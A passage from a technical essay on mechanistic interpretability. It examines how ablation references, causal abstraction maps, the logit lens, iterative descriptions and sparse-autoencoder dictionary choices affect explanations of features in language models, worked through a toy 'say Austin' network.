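The next table shows how the target changes on the question about Texas when one source takes a different value. It uses the toy network with the extra feature from the previous section, English text. That feature contributes 4 on every input, and the constant is −7.

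| Source changed | Zero | Mean of the four inputs | Value on "the capital of France" | Value on a remark on Dallas | Value on a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "capital" | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| English text | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

English text matters as much as "Texas" when the reference is zero, but not at all with any other reference in the table. This kind of sensitivity also appears outside toy examples. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and others, who found that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

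One reply is that each reference value corresponds to a different comparison, and which source matters depends on the comparison, as it does with attributions. Once we specify the comparison an explanation makes, there is no remaining dispute about which reference value is correct.

Zero is also a more reasonable default for dictionary features than for neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of dictionaries of 1 million to 34 million, so nearly every feature is normally zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to features that are almost always active, such as one for English text.

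The outcome is also measured against a reference. In the Kobe Bryant example, some alternatives to "Albany" made the method pick out features for trivia questions or geographical locations. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to answer with a city, which matters when the alternative isn't one.

### States the network never enters

In the last column of the table, inserting the recipe feature's activation raises the target from 1 to 4. Each activation in that run comes from a real input, but none of the four inputs combines a recipe with a question about Texas. So an intervention can reveal an effect that never occurs in normal use.

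Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output noticeably, but a transcoder feature's activation is never negative on real text. They think their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the stronger intervention compensates for the missing part. This is plausible, but the model's response to an activation the feature can never have is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does.

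Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, uses real activations to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis specifies which sources matter and which of their properties matter. The researcher replaces each of these sources with its activation on another input that shares those properties, and replaces everything else the target reads with activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should stay the same.

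Suppose the hypothesis is that only E matters to "say Austin". We then give "Texas", "capital" and the recipe feature their activations from one of the four inputs, chosen at random. "Say Austin" is active in a quarter of the runs whether E is on or off, so the test correctly rejects the hypothesis.

The correct hypothesis, "Texas AND capital", also fails. The recipe feature takes its activation from a random input, and a quarter of the time that input is the recipe. In those runs, the target rises from 1 to 4 on the question about Texas, and from 0 to 2 on both the remark about Dallas and the capital of France.

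Taking all the sources from a single input on which the hypothesis predicts the same result would avoid unrealistic combinations. "Texas AND capital" would then pass, but so would E, because on these data every input with the same value of E has the same target activation. The experiment would only compare recorded activations, as the predictive definition does. Distinguishing a cause from something that merely accompanies it requires separating features that normally occur together, and some of the resulting combinations will be unrealistic. More varied inputs reduce the problem, but they can't remove it for features that always occur together.

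### From features to an algorithm

An explanation written for people usually has simpler variables than the network does. "Active when the text is about both Texas and capitals" has two yes-or-no variables, while the features behind it have continuous activations and may be spread over several dictionary elements. Causal abstraction is a precise condition under which the simple description is true of the network.

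Geiger and colleagues treat the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$ as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing them. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the translated intervention in the algorithm and running that.

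One of their examples is a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs show the same relation. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and finally whether these two answers agree. Two of the network's neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. They have equal values exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent the first check.

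A researcher can test this by running the network on an input where both pairs match, so that the answer is "same relation", but setting the two neurons to the values they have on an input whose first pair differs. In the algorithm, the first check then fails while the second succeeds, so the answer should change to "different relation". If the network's output matches the algorithm's for all such swaps, the algorithm describes how the network computes its answer as well as what the answer is.

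Geiger and colleagues built that network by hand. In a network trained on the same task, researchers had earlier found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They first had to rotate a layer's activation space so that each variable corresponded to certain directions. They now find such rotations with distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation until swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right.

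### The objection from arbitrary maps

If a trained rotation is acceptable, a more complicated map might be too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with no limit on the map, virtually any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves that task. Their proof relies on several assumptions that they consider reasonable in practice. The two most important are that each layer's activity preserves all the information in the input, and that for every possible output, some activity in each layer would produce it.

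Roughly, the first assumption means that the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from a layer's activity, even if the network never computes that variable. Under the second assumption, there is always some activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires after a swap, and the map can be complicated enough to select it. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

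Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Such a map could also align it with the trained versions of two small Pythia models that fail at the task. On the task with two pairs, the non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks.

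![]()

The philosophers Putnam and Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that on a naive account of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation, almost anything carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and then the final answer, but never separately computes whether the second pair matches. Comparing its two results recovers the missing variable, so a suitable map can redescribe the circuit as one that checks both pairs. But setting a variable in the new description means rewriting more than one of the original circuit's rules, so it is strange to call this changing a single part.

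The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps. In their largest model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. But restricting the maps to linear ones needs justification, since a network could store some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that do, but they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. For such models, linear maps are a sensible default until someone finds a counterexample.

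It also helps to test a map on inputs that differ from the training inputs in some way the explanation treats as irrelevant. An ordinary held-out test isn't enough, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments generalised to unseen inputs. When they used different names for training and testing, however, the non-linear map's accuracy was low, so it had not found a general way to read the order of names from the model.

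The objection is weaker against explanations that use dictionary features. Training the dictionary fixes the direction for "Texas" before anyone proposes an explanation of "say Austin", so a researcher can't keep adjusting that direction to get the desired response from the target. Researchers regain some of that freedom when they choose which features to group or which layers to intervene on after seeing the results.

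### When several explanations pass

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. The toy network shows one way this can happen. With the recipe feature off, three formulas agree on every intervention that switches "Texas" and "capital" fully on or off:

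| "Texas" and "capital" set to | max(0, 2A + 2B − 3) | A × B | The smaller of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The first formula differs from the other two at intermediate activations, which no real input produces in the toy network. If we only care about real inputs, the three formulas are therefore the same explanation in different notation. But only the first is right if we plan to steer the model by turning "Texas" down slightly.

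Other alternatives are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm that checks both pairs separately and another that has an intermediate variable only for the first pair. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly in every layer. These results don't contradict each other, because the second algorithm is the first with a step left out. Likewise, "Dallas" and "Texas" can both belong in an explanation of "say Austin", as long as the explanation places one before the other.

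The hard cases are those where the alternatives differ on what the network does. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm with that exception built in matches the network perfectly, so by the strict definition the network implements the second algorithm and makes no mistake. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because simple algorithms tend to predict better in general. If so, interventions can rule out explanations like E, but choosing among the rest still requires judging how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

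## Can later features explain a feature, and where does the chain end?

Every definition so far explains a feature by what activates it. Sharkey's backward loop instead explains a feature by its effects on later features and on the output. Under this definition, an explanation of a feature X in terms of later features is valid if it correctly predicts how those features change when a researcher changes X.

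Features with the same causes can have different effects because a feature reads from one direction and writes to another. For example, two features might be active on exactly the same mentions of Texas, but one activates "say Austin" and the other suppresses the names of other states. A list of their causes could not distinguish them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore requires a faithful description to cover both causes and effects. It reports that output descriptions are often more abstract versions of input descriptions, and that combining the two sometimes gives a new meaning.

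A feature's effects also depend on context. In the toy network, ablating "Texas" doesn't change "say Austin" on the remark about Dallas, because "capital" is inactive there. The explanation "Texas activates 'say Austin'" is therefore incomplete without the condition "if 'capital' is also active".

### The logit lens and "say X" features

The easiest effect to calculate is a feature's direct effect on the next word. The logit lens gives it as the product of the feature's decoder vector $d_i$ and the matrix that scores output tokens, $W_U$:

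$$\ell_i = d_i W_U.$$

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores in $\ell_i$ and suppresses those with the lowest. Suppose that in the toy network the column of $W_U$ for "Austin" is (1, 2), the column for "Dallas" is (1, −0.5), and "say Austin" has the decoder vector (1, 2). Ignoring normalisation, the scores are:

| Feature | Decoder vector | Score for "Austin" | Score for "Dallas" |
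|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "capital" | (0, 1) | 2 | −0.5 |
| "say Austin" | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |

The logit lens works well for "say Austin". But for "Texas", it gives both cities the same score, although "Texas" helps the network choose Austin. On the question about Texas, ablating "Texas" lowers the score of "Austin" by 6. The logit lens measures only the direct effect, which accounts for 1 point of this. The other 5 come from switching off "say Austin".

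Researchers often name a feature like "say Austin" after the word it promotes, because the passages that activate it may have little in common except what comes next. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) uses "Say" for promoted tokens, as in "Say closing parenthesis", and "Don't Say" for suppressed ones.

### What the weights show at each depth

"Say X" features are more common in some layers than in others. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied the logit lens to dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared each encoder vector with every token's embedding to find which input tokens would activate the feature. Both calculations can be done without running the model on any text.

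A feature counted as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model qualified. The share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama, almost no early features had a coherent list of output tokens, but over half did in the final layer. Coherent lists of input tokens followed the opposite pattern, with almost none after the first third of the model.

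The difference probably comes from the embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses separate matrices. A Gemma feature's encoder and decoder vectors also point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in most layers. So a Gemma feature that detects the word "freezer" will tend to look like one that promotes it, and some of the early "output" features in Gemma may be input features.

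The exact shares mean little because they depend on the cutoffs. For Gemma 2 9B, the average share was 50.5% with loose cutoffs and 10.0% with strict ones. The pattern across layers hardly changed, so it is more reliable.

Liu and Deng then used ablation to test the output lists in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. They took up to 100 semantic features per layer, removed each one at the point in a text where it was most active, and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same point and had a decoder vector of similar length. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for non-semantic ones. For semantic features in Gemma, it was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40.

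Part of this gap is expected, because the token came from the semantic feature's own list. The semantic features also changed the overall distribution of next-token probabilities much more, which is better evidence. But they were at their peak activation, while the comparison features only had to be active, so differences in activation may explain some of the gap. The test also used absolute changes, so it doesn't confirm that the features raise the scores of their top tokens.

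A feature can affect attention as well as words. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder vectors by the matrices that determine where the heads of the next attention layer attend. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would direct more than 95% of its attention to ten features in the dictionary. About 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B met this condition, compared with 10% in Llama. Removing a query specialist typically changed the head's attention about 100 times as much as removing a comparison feature did.

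In both model families, features interacted most strongly with attention in the middle layers. A middle-layer feature may therefore have a definite effect on which earlier words the network uses, even if the words it promotes look like junk. This analysis covers only the next layer, and it makes each feature compete with every other feature in the dictionary, although only a small fraction of them are active on a real text.

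These ablations remove what a feature writes, so they show what depended on the feature but not what activated it. Liu and Deng therefore have no causal test of their input lists, only a language model's judgement that the lists are coherent.

### Features in the middle

Zhuo and colleagues built a similar view of depth into their labelling prompt. They trained dictionaries of about a million features on layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers. To label a feature, GPT-5.5 used ten passages that activate it, the ten tokens it promotes most, the ten it suppresses most, and its depth in the model.

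In their account, activating passages are usually enough to label an early feature, while promoted tokens are more informative for a late one. For a middle feature, neither is typically conclusive, so GPT-5.5 has to combine them. If the two conflict, GPT-5.5 is instructed to follow the clearer one and use depth only as a tiebreaker. It can also answer "Uninterpretable".

This is a sensible way to write short labels, but for the cat feature that promotes "cute", following the clearer signal would discard half of the description. The labels also aren't independent evidence that features differ by depth, because GPT-5.5's prompt describes what to expect in early, middle and late layers. The prompt also includes no information about other hidden features, which Sharkey thought was needed to explain some features.

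### Too many effects to list

Later features could supply this information, but a feature may affect too many of them. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells, and measured the effects on every feature in the later layers. The main experiment covered 120 ablated features and 200 cells. An effect counted as significant if it was consistent across cells and its standardised size exceeded 0.5.

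Ablating one feature in layer 0, labelled "Golgi organization" after a structure inside cells, significantly changed 8,028 features in the 17 later layers, about a tenth of the total there. The average across the 30 layer 0 features tested was 2,459 changed features. About 80% of the significant effects in the main experiment were decreases in activation. A decrease means the ablated feature had been supporting the later one, although Kendiukhov calls these connections inhibitory.

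Many of the 8,028 effects are probably indirect, like that of "Dallas" on "say Austin". A list of only direct effects would be shorter, but it would leave out effects like this one, which a researcher may want to know about. Ranking the effects by standardised size has a problem too, since a tiny change can rank high if it is consistent enough. A feature can also have many causes. One feature in layer 16 responded to 93 of the 120 ablations.

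Looking at which features tend to be active together might predict the effects with less computation. In three pairs of layers, Kendiukhov found that 91–95% of the affected features also appeared in a list based on co-activation, and took this as validation of both methods. But the co-activation lists contained 89–95% of all features in those layers, so one would expect about the same overlap by chance.

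### When two features explain each other

Explaining features by both their causes and their effects can also lead to circular explanations. "Texas" would be explained as a feature that helps activate "say Austin", and "say Austin" as a feature that "Texas" helps activate. Both descriptions are true, but they state the same connection twice. A reader who didn't already know what either feature represents couldn't learn it from them.

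Suppose the network also has features for "California" and "say Sacramento", with the same weights as the Texas pair. Swapping the two pairs would leave every connection unchanged, so we can't tell from the connections alone which pair is about Texas. We need a fact about the network's inputs or outputs, and one is enough, such as that the word "Texas" activates the first feature in one of the pairs.

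Zhuo and colleagues avoid the same sort of circularity when they describe experts by the features to which they contribute most. For one expert in layer 30, 86.7% of the sampled features had labels related to Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. This result is informative because the labels came from text and promoted tokens, not from the experts.

Sharkey's procedure anchors explanations at both ends, in the input data and the output. It also describes every layer directly by the data, so no feature depends entirely on a chain of other descriptions. But these direct descriptions are often weakest in the middle layers. Around layer 11 of Llama, fewer than 1% of features had coherent input tokens, and fewer than 1% had coherent output tokens. Passages can still anchor a feature that responds to a topic or a phrase, but single tokens rarely can at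 that depth.

The iterative loop repeats the process but adds no new anchors, and nothing guarantees that the descriptions will settle. A simple model shows why. Let $x_r$ and $y_r$ measure how strongly the descriptions of two connected features mention Texas after $r$ rounds, where the right answer for both is 1. Each new description combines direct evidence $a$, with weight $\alpha$, and the other feature's previous description:

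$$x_{r+1} = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\,y_r, \qquad y_{r+1} = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\,x_r.$$

If one description starts out correct ($x_0 = 1$) and the other wrong ($y_0 = 0$), and there is no direct evidence ($\alpha = 0$), updating both at once makes them swap values forever. If we instead update $x$ first and then use its new value to update $y$, both become 0 and stay there, so the descriptions converge on the wrong answer.

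With $\alpha = 0.2$ and correct evidence ($a = 1$), both descriptions approach 1. The largest error shrinks by 20% per round and is about 0.11 after ten rounds. If the evidence is misleading, say $a = 0.5$, both approach 0.5 at the same rate. So anchors can make repeated passes converge, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the anchors.

Verbal descriptions may behave worse than these numbers. A language model could alternate between two interpretations, or drift towards labels vague enough to fit every neighbour. An early mistake in one feature's description could also spread to the descriptions of other features, which would then seem to confirm it. Sharkey's procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds, R, and his sketch includes no test of whether the last round improved anything.

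### Losses along the chain

Even a well-anchored chain of explanations can lose accuracy with each step. If every step keeps 90% of the information and these fractions multiply, six steps keep $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$.

| Kept at each step | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Each step would have to keep about 98.3% for 90% to remain after six steps. An explanation that looks good for neighbouring layers may therefore be poor for a whole network.

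The multiplication is exact when each feature equals the previous one times a constant, plus independent noise. The correlations between neighbours then multiply along the chain, and so do the shares of variance explained. But the losses in a real network may overlap. If every step misses the same 10%, for example because every description ignores attention, 90% remains after six steps. If every step loses a different 10% of the original information, only 40% remains.

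Thresholds also break the rule, because they can magnify an error or remove it completely. On the question about Texas, reducing "Texas" and "capital" to 0.9 each gives 1.8 + 1.8 − 3 = 0.6, so a 10% loss in the sources becomes a 40% loss in the target. On the question about the capital of France, an error that raises "Texas" from 0 to 0.4 gives 0.8 + 2 − 3 = −0.2, so the target correctly stays at 0.

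Not every explanation has to pass through the whole chain. The residual stream can carry a feature through several layers almost unchanged, and a description taken directly from the data can correct an earlier mistake. Researchers can also measure the real activations at each layer instead of calculating them from the previous explanation, which stops numerical errors from building up. But this doesn't fix faulty descriptions, such as the incomplete ones WeightLens inherits from earlier features.

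### Can a web do without a foundation?

One reply to the circularity problem is that descriptions don't need a foundation if there are enough of them and they constrain one another, as crossing answers do in a crossword.

This point has some merit. The Texas and California pairs could be exchanged only because their connections were identical. In a dictionary of thousands of features with varied connections, few exchanges would leave all the weights unchanged, so a small number of anchors might be enough to identify the rest. Some uses don't need anchors. The formula $\max(0, 2A + 2B + 3D - 3)$ predicts the target's activation even if the reader doesn't know what A, B and D represent.

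There is also evidence that knowing what a feature promotes can help to find what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* reports that output-based methods found activating inputs for "dead" features in Gemma 2 dictionaries, meaning features with no previously known activating input.

However, a crossword also needs clues, because many different sets of words would fit the grid without them. If someone labelled the "Texas" feature "Ohio" and the "say Austin" feature "say Columbus", the two labels would fit together, and only the network's inputs or outputs would reveal the mistake. Relating features to each other can therefore extend what we learn from a few features described from inputs or outputs, but we still need those few. We could test how far this works by hiding a middle feature's label, inferring it from the descriptions of its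 neighbours, and checking the result on passages that nobody had used to write any of those descriptions.

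## Does the explanation depend on which features one starts with?

The definitions so far take the dictionary as given and relate features in different layers. One can also explain a feature by splitting it into smaller features of the same layer. The splitting ends only if there are features that can't be split further and that every good dictionary contains. Current dictionaries don't seem to provide such features, so the sources in an explanation depend partly on how the dictionary was trained.

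### Features as sums of smaller features

On the compositional definition, smaller features explain a feature if a short weighted sum of their directions comes close to its decoder vector:

$$d_t \approx \sum_j m_j\, q_j.$$

Here $q_j$ is the direction of component $j$ and $m_j$ is its weight, which is zero for most components.

A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of another sparse autoencoder. It automatically approximates each vector as a sum of a few components. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 components on a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 small. It used about four components per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein combined components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for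 the Android operating system combined components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini read the labels of a feature's components and tried to pick that feature's label out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, against 20% by chance. The components clearly capture some of the meaning, but GPT-4o-mini had written the component labels after reading the labels of the features that contain them, which made the test easier. The sums also account for only 55.47% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

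### What such a sum explains

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives an example with neurons as the components. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". None of the neurons they examined in layer 22 represented red alone, but they had trained a transcoder in which one feature had only "red" among its strongest activations. Four neurons approximate its decoder vector:

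| Neuron | What activates it | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", but also "transparent" and similar words | 0.68 |
| 7405 | colour words | 0.38 |
| 10100 | "rid", "rig", "rip" | 0.15 |
| 4137 | "R" | 0.09 |

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, and neuron 5039 alone has 0.73. Squaring these figures shows that the sum captures 72% of the vector's squared length and the single neuron captures 53%. The colour neuron presumably helps to separate "red" from "transparent".

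This sum describes what the feature writes, not what activates it. It can therefore help to explain the feature's direct effects. If $r$ is the part of the decoder vector that the sum misses, the virtual weight to a later feature with encoder vector $e$ is

$$d_t \cdot e = \sum_j m_j\,(q_j \cdot e) + r \cdot e.$$

In the toy network, the recipe feature's decoder vector is (0.7, 0.8), which is exactly 0.7 × "Texas" + 0.8 × "capital". This is why its virtual weight to "say Austin" is 0.7 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3. But neither "Texas" nor "capital" activates the recipe feature, and recipes have nothing to do with either. The sum therefore explains the interference but not what the recipe feature means.

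The toy network makes the danger look greater than it is, because in two dimensions any direction is a sum of two others. With four components in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a sum is less likely to match a feature by accident. One can also check whether the components are active when the feature is. In another transcoder for the same layer of Gemma, a feature's closest neuron was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time that the feature was active, compared with about 1% by chance. This is good evidence that the sums reflect real activity, but it isn't evidence of causation, because the transcoder's features and the MLP's neurons read the same input and neither activates the other.

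### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be split. To test whether any dictionary size provides such a set, they compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

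Some features lowered the error because the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 lacked a close match in the smaller dictionary. Other features raised the error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already represented. So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and the meta-SAE had already shown that features in a large one weren't atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to yield canonical units, though they did not test the largest ones and are unsure whether such units exist.

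A larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines this as a case where the narrow features activate on sets of inputs that hardly overlap and that together roughly make up the inputs that activate the broad feature. For example, one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l".

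Suppose the "Texas" feature splits into five, one each for Texas in geography, politics, sport, history and food, all with the same decoder vector. On any one question about the capital of Texas, one of the five contributes 2 to "say Austin", and the explanation works as before. But the rule for all inputs is now "(any of the five) AND capital". If the five are equally common, each has a fifth of the original feature's average effect, so a researcher who drops sources with small effects might drop them all. Grouping the five into a supernode avoids this, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

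Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so two are active on a blue square. A large one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the merged version because, as *Tree SAE* (2026) points out for "red triangle", it can reconstruct the activity equally well with fewer active features.

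Merging changes an explanation more than splitting does. A larger dictionary for the toy network might contain a feature "capital of Texas" with the decoder vector (1, 1). Its virtual weight to "say Austin" is 4, and 4 − 3 = 1, so it activates the target by itself. Although the network hasn't changed, the explanation no longer shows that it needs both "Texas" and "capital". To recover that fact, one has to explain what activates "capital of Texas".

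### Features that go silent

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that had a feature for words starting with S. The feature seemed to work on most such words, but it was inactive on "short". A different feature, which responds only to variants of "short", was active instead.

The "short" feature had absorbed part of the general "starts with S" feature. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it writes a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for S as the word's first letter fell sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's output, ablating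 it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. The word "short" always starts with S, so the general "starts with S" feature and the specific "short" feature would both have to be active each time the word occurs. Training can reduce this to one active feature by adding the general direction to the specific feature and keeping the general feature inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one could only be active together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two.

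An explanation that cites an absorbed feature fails on some inputs for no visible reason. Dallas is in Texas, so suppose that a "Dallas" feature in the same dictionary absorbs "Texas". Its decoder vector changes from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), and its virtual weight to "say Austin" from 0 to 2. On the question about the state that Dallas is in, "Texas" is now silent:

| Explanation of "say Austin" | Prediction on the Dallas question | Prediction when the question names only Texas |
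|---|---|---|
| "Texas" AND "capital" | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| "Dallas" AND "capital" | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| ("Texas" OR "Dallas") AND "capital" | 1 | 1 |

Ablating "Texas" on the Dallas question would have no effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network answers without representing the state. Composition would help by revealing the "Texas" direction inside the "Dallas" feature. Chanin and colleagues hope that an extension of meta-SAEs may reduce the problem. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by others, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

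### Training again from another seed

Sparse autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They matched each feature with one in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for one in Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

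Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The closest available match in the dictionary trained with the other seed had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Features that more seeds share have better labels on average, so a good label is some evidence that a second dictionary would contain the feature, but it doesn't guarantee this.

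If two dictionaries reconstruct the same activity exactly, their source features give a fixed target the same total input, but they can divide it differently. On the question about Texas, the toy network's residual stream is (1, 1). One dictionary splits this into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute 2 each to "say Austin". Another might split it into (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), which contribute 3 and 1. The target's activation is 1 either way. In practice the target also comes from a dictionary, so a dictionary trained with another seed may not contain it.

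*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one dictionary reappeared on average in about 75% of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, the kind of activity and the matching rule all differ. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other dictionaries or almost none. Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

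The unstable features also covered much the same subspace (set of directions) under each seed. An explanation that cites the subspace might therefore apply to another dictionary even when an explanation that cites a single feature wouldn't.

Part of the variation seems to come directly from the starting weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in one type of transcoder, features that didn't match a neuron often stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their directions before and after training. When the encoder vectors started at neuron directions instead, 92% of them ended up similar to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. In a smaller comparison, starting at neuron directions raised the reconstruction error only from 19.5% to 20.9%, so reconstruction alone gives little reason to prefer one of these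 very different dictionaries.

The explanation also depends on the rule that decides which features are active. Many recent dictionaries use TopK, which keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) ablated single features in five pairs of such dictionaries for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In 74–89% of cases, some feature in the next layer crossed the cutoff. When that happened, the features that entered or left the top $k$ accounted for most of the change in activations. In a pair of ordinary ReLU dictionaries, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

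An ordinary attribution graph misses these crossings. Recalculating the top $k$ reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair. But it made predictions of the model's output worse on a grammar task, because the crossings implied a larger change than the model made. This suggests that some of the apparent switching comes from the dictionary rather than the network. Li also found that a graph lost much of its content when transferred to a dictionary trained from another seed, and that the lost content was on features just below the cutoff. So the second dictionary may contain the right source feature even though the cutoff leaves it inactive.

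### Large features with poor labels

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that for attributions to a dictionary's features to be meaningful, each feature should be an "atomic interpretable unit", a basic unit that receives credit without being split further. They derive five criteria: each feature has one meaning, no two features share a meaning, the dictionary covers all the relevant concepts, no feature is permanently inactive, and only a few features are active on any input.

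Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 dictionaries, paying special attention to dominant features, which supply a large share of the total activation on an average input. To test each label, they had a language model use it to rank three passages by how strongly each activates the feature. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, against about 17% by chance. They interpret the gap as hidden polysemanticity, but it is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven dictionary designs. Dominance also measures activation rather than effect on the output. However, attributions grow with activation, so dominant features will tend to rank high among a target's sources, where a misleading label distorts the explanation most.

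The evidence for redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

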